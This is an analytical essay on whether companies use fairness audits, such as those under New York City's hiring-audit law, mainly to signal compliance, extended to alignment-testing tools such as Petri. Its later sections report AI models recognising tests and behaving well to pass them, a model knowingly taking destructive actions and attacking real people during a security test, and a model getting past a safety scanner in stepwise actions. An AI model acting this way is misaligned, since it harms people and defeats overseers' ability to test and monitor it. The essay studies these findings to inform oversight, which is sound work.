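Unlike the participants in those experiments, who had little reason to impress anyone, companies that build models about people usually have someone to convince, such as a regulator, a large customer or a court. Critics suspect that companies run the toolkits mainly to signal compliance. Because even a repaired model makes good publicity, this hypothesis can be made to fit any evidence unless we specify what it predicts and what would count against it.

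### What signaling would look like

If companies run toolkits mainly for show, four things should follow:

- They choose the metric, or the data behind it, after seeing the results. A company that names its metric and threshold in advance and then publishes a bad result would be evidence against this.
- They measure gaps but don't shrink them. Evidence against this would be a record of repairs that followed bad results.
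- Bad results never delay a launch. One delay would refute the strict version, and regular delays would refute a looser one.
- They write their reports for outsiders. Reports that go first to the people who can change the model would be evidence against this.

None of these would be conclusive on its own. A team may measure a gap and have a good reason not to correct it, as LinkedIn argued about its harassment model.

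Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for cases where an organization adopts a formal policy and its daily work carries on as before. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977 as a way for organizations to look legitimate without disrupting their work. It can happen without anyone lying, because the compliance department may take a fairness policy seriously while the engineers barely know it exists.

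In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues point to two precedents in American law. Lauren Edelman studied how companies responded to anti-discrimination law by building up human resources departments and procedures. Courts treated these procedures as evidence of diligence even where practices had not changed. Ari Waldman later observed a similar pattern in privacy. Vague laws encourage this because they leave companies to work out what compliance looks like.

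### What New York City's Local Law 144 requires

The best place to look for signaling is a law that requires companies to publish fairness metrics. New York City passed such a law, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

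New York City's AI hiring law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. It applies if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. The employer must then hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

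For software that selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that advances. For software that only scores them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The main figure is then:

impact ratio = the group's rate / the rate of the group with the highest rate

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. This is the same calculation used to compare the lender's approval rates, and AIF360 or Fairlearn can do it in a line or two of code.

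In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe specialized software from their company, Eticas.ai, that narrows the company's broader auditing method to what the law requires. They also criticize those requirements, including the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data.

Under the median rule, an employer can comply with the law and still miss a large disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose a program scores 500 men and 500 women, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, of whom 40 are men and 10 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

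The law also sets no minimum ratio and leaves mitigation entirely to the employer. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, though other discrimination laws would still apply. According to Wright and colleagues, the reasoning is that job seekers would avoid employers with biased software, and employers would look for fairer products.

### The four-fifths rule

Many readers of these audits compare the impact ratio with 0.8 anyway. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The rule is only a guide to when to look more closely, and a result on either side of 80% doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law.

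In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) describes the broader legal question as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces much of this law. A warehouse might lawfully use a lifting test that few women pass if the job involves that much lifting and no fairer test would do. A test with a ratio of 0.85 could still cause legal trouble if it is unrelated to the job.

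Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that AI researchers turned the four-fifths rule, one piece of discrimination law, into a "disparate impact" metric that popular fairness toolkits now contain. They argue that the metric adds an idea of what is permissible that was not in the original rule. An analyst who reads "disparate impact: 0.83" may conclude that the model is legal, even though nobody has asked whether its inputs are relevant to the job.

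The ratio can mislead even as a rule of thumb. A program that advances 95% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.84, but it rejects women four times as often as men. The ratio also ignores sample size. Chance could easily explain a ratio of 0.6 when 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance, but it almost certainly doesn't explain a ratio of 0.84 when 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women advance.

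### Few employers posted an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers drew most of the sample from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

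Wright and colleagues explain why these figures can't show how many employers broke the law. The law doesn't cover employers that don't use such software, or that use it but give more weight to an interview. Outsiders can't see how much weight a score gets, so they can't tell an employer that broke the law from one the law doesn't cover. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

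If a bias audit were a cheap way to look responsible, as the signaling hypothesis suggests, many more companies should have wanted one on their websites, but most posted nothing. A likely reason is that plaintiffs can use an audit as evidence in a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for noncompliance at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

There is better evidence that employers chose which audits to show. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. (The paper also says 96% were above 0.8, which would leave about 15 below it, but either number is small.) In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report in which two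 groups had ratios below 0.8, though possibly because it had stopped using the software in New York.

### More audits, and more bad results

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organizations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

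This result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one, because one study counted ratios and the other counted audits, each of which contains many ratios. Most ratios can look good even when a majority of audits contain a low one. For example, if one ratio in 20 were low and each audit had 15 independent ratios, 54% of audits would have at least one low ratio.

The result still counts against the cynical view, because more than half of the audits disclosed something that a plaintiff's lawyer or a journalist could use. Employers that posted an audit did not reliably hide the bad results. Any selection probably happened earlier, when employers decided whether the law applied to them and whether to post anything.

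The bigger problem may be that the published ratios omit some applicants. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and the auditors had to exclude them from the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If the earlier example with 100 men and 100 women also included 20 applicants who did not state their sex, and all 20 were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and their impact ratio would be 0.67. If the software advanced all 20 women, the ratio would be 1.0.

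With this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. The true share is unknown, but a reported ratio of 0.85 is much less reassuring when most applicants are missing from the data.

Some audits provided almost no evidence of how the software treated real people. The law allows auditors to use test data when there isn't enough historical data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. When auditors use historical data, they may pool records from several employers that use the same product, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none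 of its own applicants.

The law specifies the metric but leaves other choices open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an auditor may leave out certain historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the audit discloses this. The auditor also decides how to access the system and what evidence to collect. In general, a company can deliberately choose metrics and explanations that make a model look good. Gerchick and colleagues mention this risk, which other researchers call "discrimination-hacking", but do not show that any particular auditor did it.

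Claims about the audits often went beyond what the figures supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor graded hiring tools against its own standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. These claims, made by companies that sell software or audits, are the closest in the collection to pure signaling.

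### How the city enforced the law

A company has less reason to signal, or to comply, if nobody is checking. Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that the city had brought no cases more than a year after enforcement began. Enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants were unlikely to complain about software they didn't know an employer was using.

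The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department. DCWP had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

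Those 17 findings are only potential violations, since nobody has tested them in court. But a gap of one to 17 suggests that, for the first two years, posting an audit was mostly enough, whatever its quality. Decoupling is easiest under those conditions, because a careless audit earns the same credit as a careful one.

This may now be changing. DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with companies and demonstrations of their software. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) described an agency with more money, more staff and a new commissioner who favors aggressive enforcement, and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. The extra money and staff are real, though law firms that sell compliance advice have a reason to stress the danger.

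Federal pressure, by contrast, seems to be easing. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking disparate impact protections, although they remain part of the Civil Rights Act. If employers fear federal cases less, they may be more willing to publish a bad ratio but less concerned about improving it.

### Unsuitable tools in official guidance

A company can also end up with a misleading fairness report by following official advice in good faith. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the American non-profit World Privacy Forum, reviewed 18 AI governance tools that governments and international organizations use. Such tools include guidance and frameworks as well as software. The report concluded that 38% of the 18 tools included "faulty fixes", according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*.

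The report used this term for problematic or ineffective methods of measuring AI systems, especially their fairness and explainability. Some lacked ordinary software quality checks. Others were unsuitable outside the setting they were designed for; Watkins and colleagues make a similar complaint about the four-fifths rule. Companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google, which build many of the systems to be measured, had developed or distributed some of the methods. In comments to the US government, the World Privacy Forum warned that weak governance tools "can create a false sense of confidence".

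The sample is small, and whether a method is "faulty" is partly a matter of judgment. A metric that is wrong for a court may be fine for a first look at a loan model. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful about inferring a company's motives when it reports an unsuitable metric. The company may be signaling, or it may have picked the metric from a government document.

### What audit tools leave out

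A toolkit report is only one part of an audit. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 tools for auditing AI, including written frameworks, and draws on interviews with 35 people who build or use such tools. It sorts the tools into seven stages of an audit. Many help people evaluate a system or manage standards, but far fewer help them discover harms, communicate results or press for changes. The practitioners interviewed often adapted existing tools or built their own, and they struggled to get good data.

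The researchers also cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues. Of those surveyed, 62% used existing tools such as AIF360, but only 7% followed a standardized framework for the whole audit. Two auditors could therefore run the same library on the same model and produce reports that nobody can compare, either because one chose methods that made the model look better or because they made different choices in good faith.

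Ojewale and colleagues distinguish audits by a company's own staff from those by journalists, researchers and regulators. Internal auditors get better access, but their work may produce false assurance, which critics call "audit washing". External auditors usually work without the company's help, yet early external audits, including studies of facial recognition and criminal risk scores, fueled public campaigns and sometimes led to changes in the systems. A report written for the public can therefore have practical effects.

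### Regulation as a source of budgets and staff

Any case for the signaling hypothesis must also account for the investment that regulation brings. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners tell their managers that responsible AI work is required to sell in a regulated market, which persuades people whom an ethical argument would not. This argument works best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. A company that expects a law can write internal policies, create roles and set aside money before the law is enforced.

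Some of that money may go to people who then find real problems. A lender might hire two fairness specialists only to reassure a regulator, and a year later one of them might persuade the credit team to drop an input. Applicants would benefit despite the lender's original motive. A company's reasons for adopting a toolkit are therefore a poor guide to what the toolkit does.

The same review also cites contrary evidence, including studies from 2019 and 2024 in which organizations adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did little about the underlying harms. In a few older studies of finance, human resources and health care, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already applied, organizations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. This closely matches the sociologists' description of decoupling, and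 it occurred in the most regulated industries.

These findings are compatible if regulation produces policies and roles more reliably than it gives anyone the power to change a model. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, instead of having them fill in templates. This is sensible, though companies can also learn to write convincing justifications.

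### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more than Local Law 144. It classifies software for hiring and for scoring people's credit as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider, usually the developer, to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Other articles require risk management throughout the system's life, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy.

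The requirement to mitigate bias is an important difference. The Act also lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to find and correct bias. That could help with the missing data that undermined many of the New York audits. But the Act sets no fairness metric or pass mark, and providers of hiring and credit systems generally assess their own compliance. A provider could run Fairlearn, file the output with its technical documentation and argue that it had taken appropriate measures. The Act's effect will depend largely on whether regulators check what providers did about any bias they found.

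The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like these. Even with the original date, companies would have had only four months under the duties, too little time to show how they respond.

### How the predictions hold up

The best-supported finding is that some companies decide what to publish after they see their audit results. The evidence comes from auditors' recollections and one withdrawn report, which show that this happens but not how often. The city could find out by requiring auditors to send it every audit they complete. If the unposted audits had clearly lower impact ratios than the posted ones, that would be strong evidence of selective publication. Gerchick and colleagues already recommend a central public collection of audits, mainly to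 make them easier to find.

It is less clear whether companies measure gaps without fixing them. The 99-to-7 split between measuring and mitigating in public code fits the prediction, but most of those projects had no regulator or customer to impress. The Delft participants who treated metrics as checkboxes also fit it, but they were working through an exercise. Habit and inexperience can produce the same behavior as signaling.

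The New York audits could in principle settle this, because they repeat every year. A ratio that was low in 2023 and higher in 2024 might mean the software had been fixed. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from both years in 13 cases, but could not draw that conclusion because the reports seldom made clear whether the software had changed, and some appeared to use data from the same period in both years.

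No study has counted how many launches a bad fairness result has delayed, so that prediction is untested. The nearest evidence concerns employers that avoided the software. One told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, because of the law. Columbia News Service also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools. These were real changes in practice, since a company interested only in appearances could have bought a flattering audit instead. But the employers were responding to the law and not, as far as anyone knows, to a fairness gap that a toolkit had measured.

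Under New York's law, the audits are meant for outsiders, so posting one reveals little about an employer's motive. The audits were also poor advertising. Students looking for one clicked through 19 pages on average and often didn't find it, and none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its software. These documents seem written more to limit legal risk than to attract publicity. Inside companies, practitioners have wanted metrics to persuade colleagues and executives, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

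The strict version of the hypothesis is false, because LinkedIn and Meta both changed live systems. The evidence better fits a weaker version, that when the law requires only a number, many companies will report it or find a reason not to. Meta's housing ads show that a more demanding duty can change a system. The metric was no more sophisticated than an impact ratio, but it came with numerical targets, an outside reviewer and court oversight. New York's law had no targets or court oversight, and the employer chose and paid the independent auditor. A single case can't show which of these differences mattered most.

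## What the record suggests for alignment tooling

Fairness audits mostly concern models that score people. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, also need to know whether a model will deceive its users, sabotage their work or attack other people's computers. Alignment tooling is software for testing or monitoring whether a model behaves as its developers intend, or for explaining why it does or doesn't. Like the fairness toolkits, some of it is free and open source, and its makers hope it will change what developers build.

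There is direct evidence of how a few AI developers use alignment tools, most of it from the developers themselves. For other developers, the evidence on fairness toolkits is only an analogy.

### Three open tools and their users

Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Researchers use it to write a test once and run it on many models. Each test has a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a rule for scoring the answers.

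Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Petri in October 2025 to test for tendencies such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cooperation with harmful requests. One AI model, the auditor, simulates a scenario for the model under test. It might pose as an accountant and ask for help tidying accounts that contain signs of fraud. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript for misaligned behavior.

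Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022 for interpretability research, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. The library records a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and lets a researcher change them. If changing one set of activations reverses the model's answer, those activations probably matter to it. This requires access to the model's weights (its learned parameters), so outsiders can't do it with a closed model such as Claude.

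Petri has the best-documented users. Anthropic has included it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and reports that UK AISI made it a major part of testing whether models tend to sabotage AI research. At Anthropic, at least, this is routine use, the third of the five levels. The number of organizations using Inspect or TransformerLens is harder to establish, and download counts would have the same faults as SHAP's.

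### Five conditions for an effect

The research on fairness and explanation tools suggests five conditions that make a tool more likely to change a system.

| Condition | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| The result points to a fix | SHAP exposed leaking columns in AquaSense-ICS, and the researchers changed the benchmark |
| The tool fits existing work | People who saw Retrograde's notices throughout a task used race and gender less often than those who saw them at the end |
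| Users understand the measure | At most 5.6% of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed could accurately describe a chart's score axis |
| Someone can stop a release | The fairness specialists Smith interviewed could do little unless product teams agreed |
| Someone maintains the tool | Mim and colleagues found that 53% of fairness tool projects became inactive within three years |

Only the Retrograde comparison comes from a randomized experiment, which was small. The other conditions are inferences. Kaur and colleagues, for instance, showed that people often misread charts, but they didn't show that people who read them correctly build better models. Nobody has tested the five conditions together, and a tool could probably succeed without meeting all of them.

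### Turning a bad result into a repair

The clearest example of a result that engineers can act on directly comes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates the model's activations into text, and traced unexpected replies in Russian to malformed training data.

Other findings are precise without suggesting a remedy. In its system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its activations indicate that it is aware of crossing a line when it does. This finding rules out simple ignorance as the cause, but engineers can't tell from it how to retrain the model. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) complains more generally that interpretability methods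 "rarely connect understanding to action".

Retraining a model to do better on a test also risks improving the score more than the behavior being tested, such as honesty in the case of a deception test. The lender's lower cutoff similarly improved a summary figure while widening one of the gaps it summarized.

### Testing as part of the release routine

The large developers meet the second condition best. Before staff could use Claude Mythos Preview in tools that let it act on its own, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about 12 sets of tests in parallel, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card. Fairness specialists who had to ask product teams for time had no comparable arrangement.

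Yet the tests run in the 24-hour window missed the most concerning behaviors, which emerged only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Good timing made it possible to act on the tests' findings, but it didn't help the tests find more. This supports combining methods, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes. OpenAI uses a fixed set of tests, monitors models during training and deployment, and runs adversarial audits of their alignment.

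### What a score means when the model recognizes the test

Specialists at these companies presumably understand their measures better than most participants in Kaur and colleagues' study understood SHAP. Their problem is that a model can detect a test and change its behavior in response.

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Interpretability researchers then subtracted a pattern of activations associated with this recognition and measured a rate of roughly 8%. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so 8% may not be the true rate either.

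The biggest difference between alignment tests and fairness metrics is that a model in an alignment test may suspect it is being tested and behave differently. A loan model doesn't approve more women during an audit unless someone programs it to, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass emissions tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

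Anthropic has a stricter measure of whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. An AI judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10 using evidence from the model's activations, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test affected a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), who writes on the forum LessWrong, points out that 43% of transcripts reached that score for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behavior.

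The size could matter a good deal. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds misaligned behavior in 10. In 430 of the 1,000, the model treated the scenario as a test and behaved well for that reason. The rate in the others is then:

10 / (1,000 − 430) = 1.75%

That is nearly twice the reported 1%, assuming the 430 scenarios were otherwise like the rest. The calculation doesn't help when the reported rate is 0%, as it was for Sonnet 4.5.

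The direction is uncertain too, because a model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

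Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators who discard those transcripts could miss the most serious warnings.

Published alignment scores are hard for outsiders to use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports improvement over Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also reports that the model is significantly more likely than earlier models to voice awareness of being tested. A customer comparing the two models can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

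### What has made developers stop

Unlike most fairness specialists, people at the large AI developers have stopped or restricted models, and the companies have published their reasons:

- OpenAI paused internal deployment of a new model after incidents in which it worked around safeguards. In one, the model got past a scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI then rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions, and added tests derived from the incidents.
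- In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to deploy, and a hold on its largest planned training run, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities.
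- OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.
- Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. A limited set of partners got it for defensive cybersecurity.

These are changes in companies' decisions, and documents from the time give the causes. By the companies' accounts, though, the causes were incidents and capability tests, which measure what a model can do. None of these decisions followed from a bad score on the kind of test Petri runs. Astra also fits this pattern, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model needed stronger safeguards because it met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability.

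Alignment was still part of the reason OpenAI slowed down. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was doing so because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The public record covers halts better than small repairs, so a bad Petri score may well have led to retraining that nobody published.

Capability thresholds may be easier to act on because the company commits to a response in advance. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model that reaches a "High" threshold can't be deployed until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Without an agreed limit for an alignment score, managers are left to argue about what is bad enough to require action, much as employers under New York's audit law had to decide what to do about a low impact ratio.

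Under the same framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. By November 2026, OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and then to release, and a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, meaning structured arguments backed by evidence, an "aspirational north star".

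Anthropic also uses test results in a formal argument about risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims, based on the company's alignment assessment, that severe, pervasive misalignment probably hasn't gone unnoticed. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, that weakens the claim.

Outsiders have more access than they did, but they cannot stop a release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note that they worked only from the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire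 and Transluce who work inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at all the leading companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Meta's housing ads also had an outside reviewer, but in that case there were numerical targets and a court to enforce them.

### Maintaining a test that models learn to recognize

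Petri has been well maintained so far. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, January 2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests harder for models to recognize. Version 3.0 lets users adjust the auditor and the model under test separately. An add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software from a model's deployment. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, so that the results will be seen as neutral.

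It is too early to know whether this will last. Petri is 14 months old, and many of the fairness projects that Mim and colleagues counted as inactive had lasted longer. A non-profit may keep a tool going after its original maker loses interest, as Fairlearn's independent community has, but the non-profit needs steady funding.

Alignment tests need to be updated as models change, unlike fairness metrics. Demographic parity means the same thing in 2026 as in 2018, so an old copy of AIF360 still calculates it correctly if the code runs. An old alignment test may run without errors but report a 0% rate of misaligned behavior because newer models recognize the test. This is much less safe than an abandoned fairness library, which tends to fail with an error message.

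Monitoring is becoming harder as well. In one common method, a second AI model reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this method work are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. For example, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

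Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. TransformerLens grew out of the older style of research. Academics can keep using it whatever Anthropic does, but a library can lose its maintainers when the field changes its view of what is useful.

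### Differences that help and differences that hurt

Adoption should be much easier for alignment tools than for fairness toolkits. Fairlearn's developers had to persuade individual teams at lenders and hospitals, and often individual volunteers. But a handful of companies build the most capable language models, and they write many of their own tools. Once Anthropic had added Petri to its assessments, it used the tool on every later Claude model.

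Developers also have a stronger interest in the results of alignment tests than in those of fairness tests, because a model that attacks another company's computers embarrasses its maker immediately, while a gap in approval rates between groups may go unnoticed. Alignment testing resembles debugging in this way, and debugging probably did more than ethics to spread SHAP. This explanation is an inference from the fairness record, though the halts at OpenAI are consistent with it.

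The same concentration means that if a handful of companies share a blind spot, hardly anyone else could notice, and the error reaches everyone who uses their models. A company that writes the test, trains the model and publishes the score can also easily signal compliance. The results published so far don't look like pure advertising. Anthropic disclosed that its 24-hour window had missed the worst behaviors and that Mythos 5 knowingly takes destructive actions. But outsiders can't see which results a company left out, which was also the problem with New York's hiring audits.

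### Companies that build on someone else's model

The fairness pattern seems most likely to recur among the many companies that build products on models they did not train. Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers questions about late payments, using a closed model from a large developer. The lender can't retrain the model or inspect its activations, so it can't use TransformerLens. But it can run Petri on the chatbot and, if the chatbot misleads borrowers, rewrite its instructions, limit what it can do, or switch to another model.

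The lender therefore has the tools and some possible fixes, but it probably lacks the other conditions. Nobody on the team may know that a score of zero can mean the model recognized the test, and the product manager wants to launch this month. The team will probably test the chatbot once before launch and file the report, which will be out of date when the developer later replaces the underlying model.

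This prediction rests on an analogy and could be wrong. Embarrassing chatbot transcripts spread faster than tables of error rates, so companies may take more care. To check, researchers could apply Cannavale and colleagues' search method to projects that import Inspect or Petri, and separate the applied projects from research and coursework. They could then ask the companies behind the applied projects for their test logs, which would show whether anyone reran the tests after the model changed and what happened to the chatbot when it failed.
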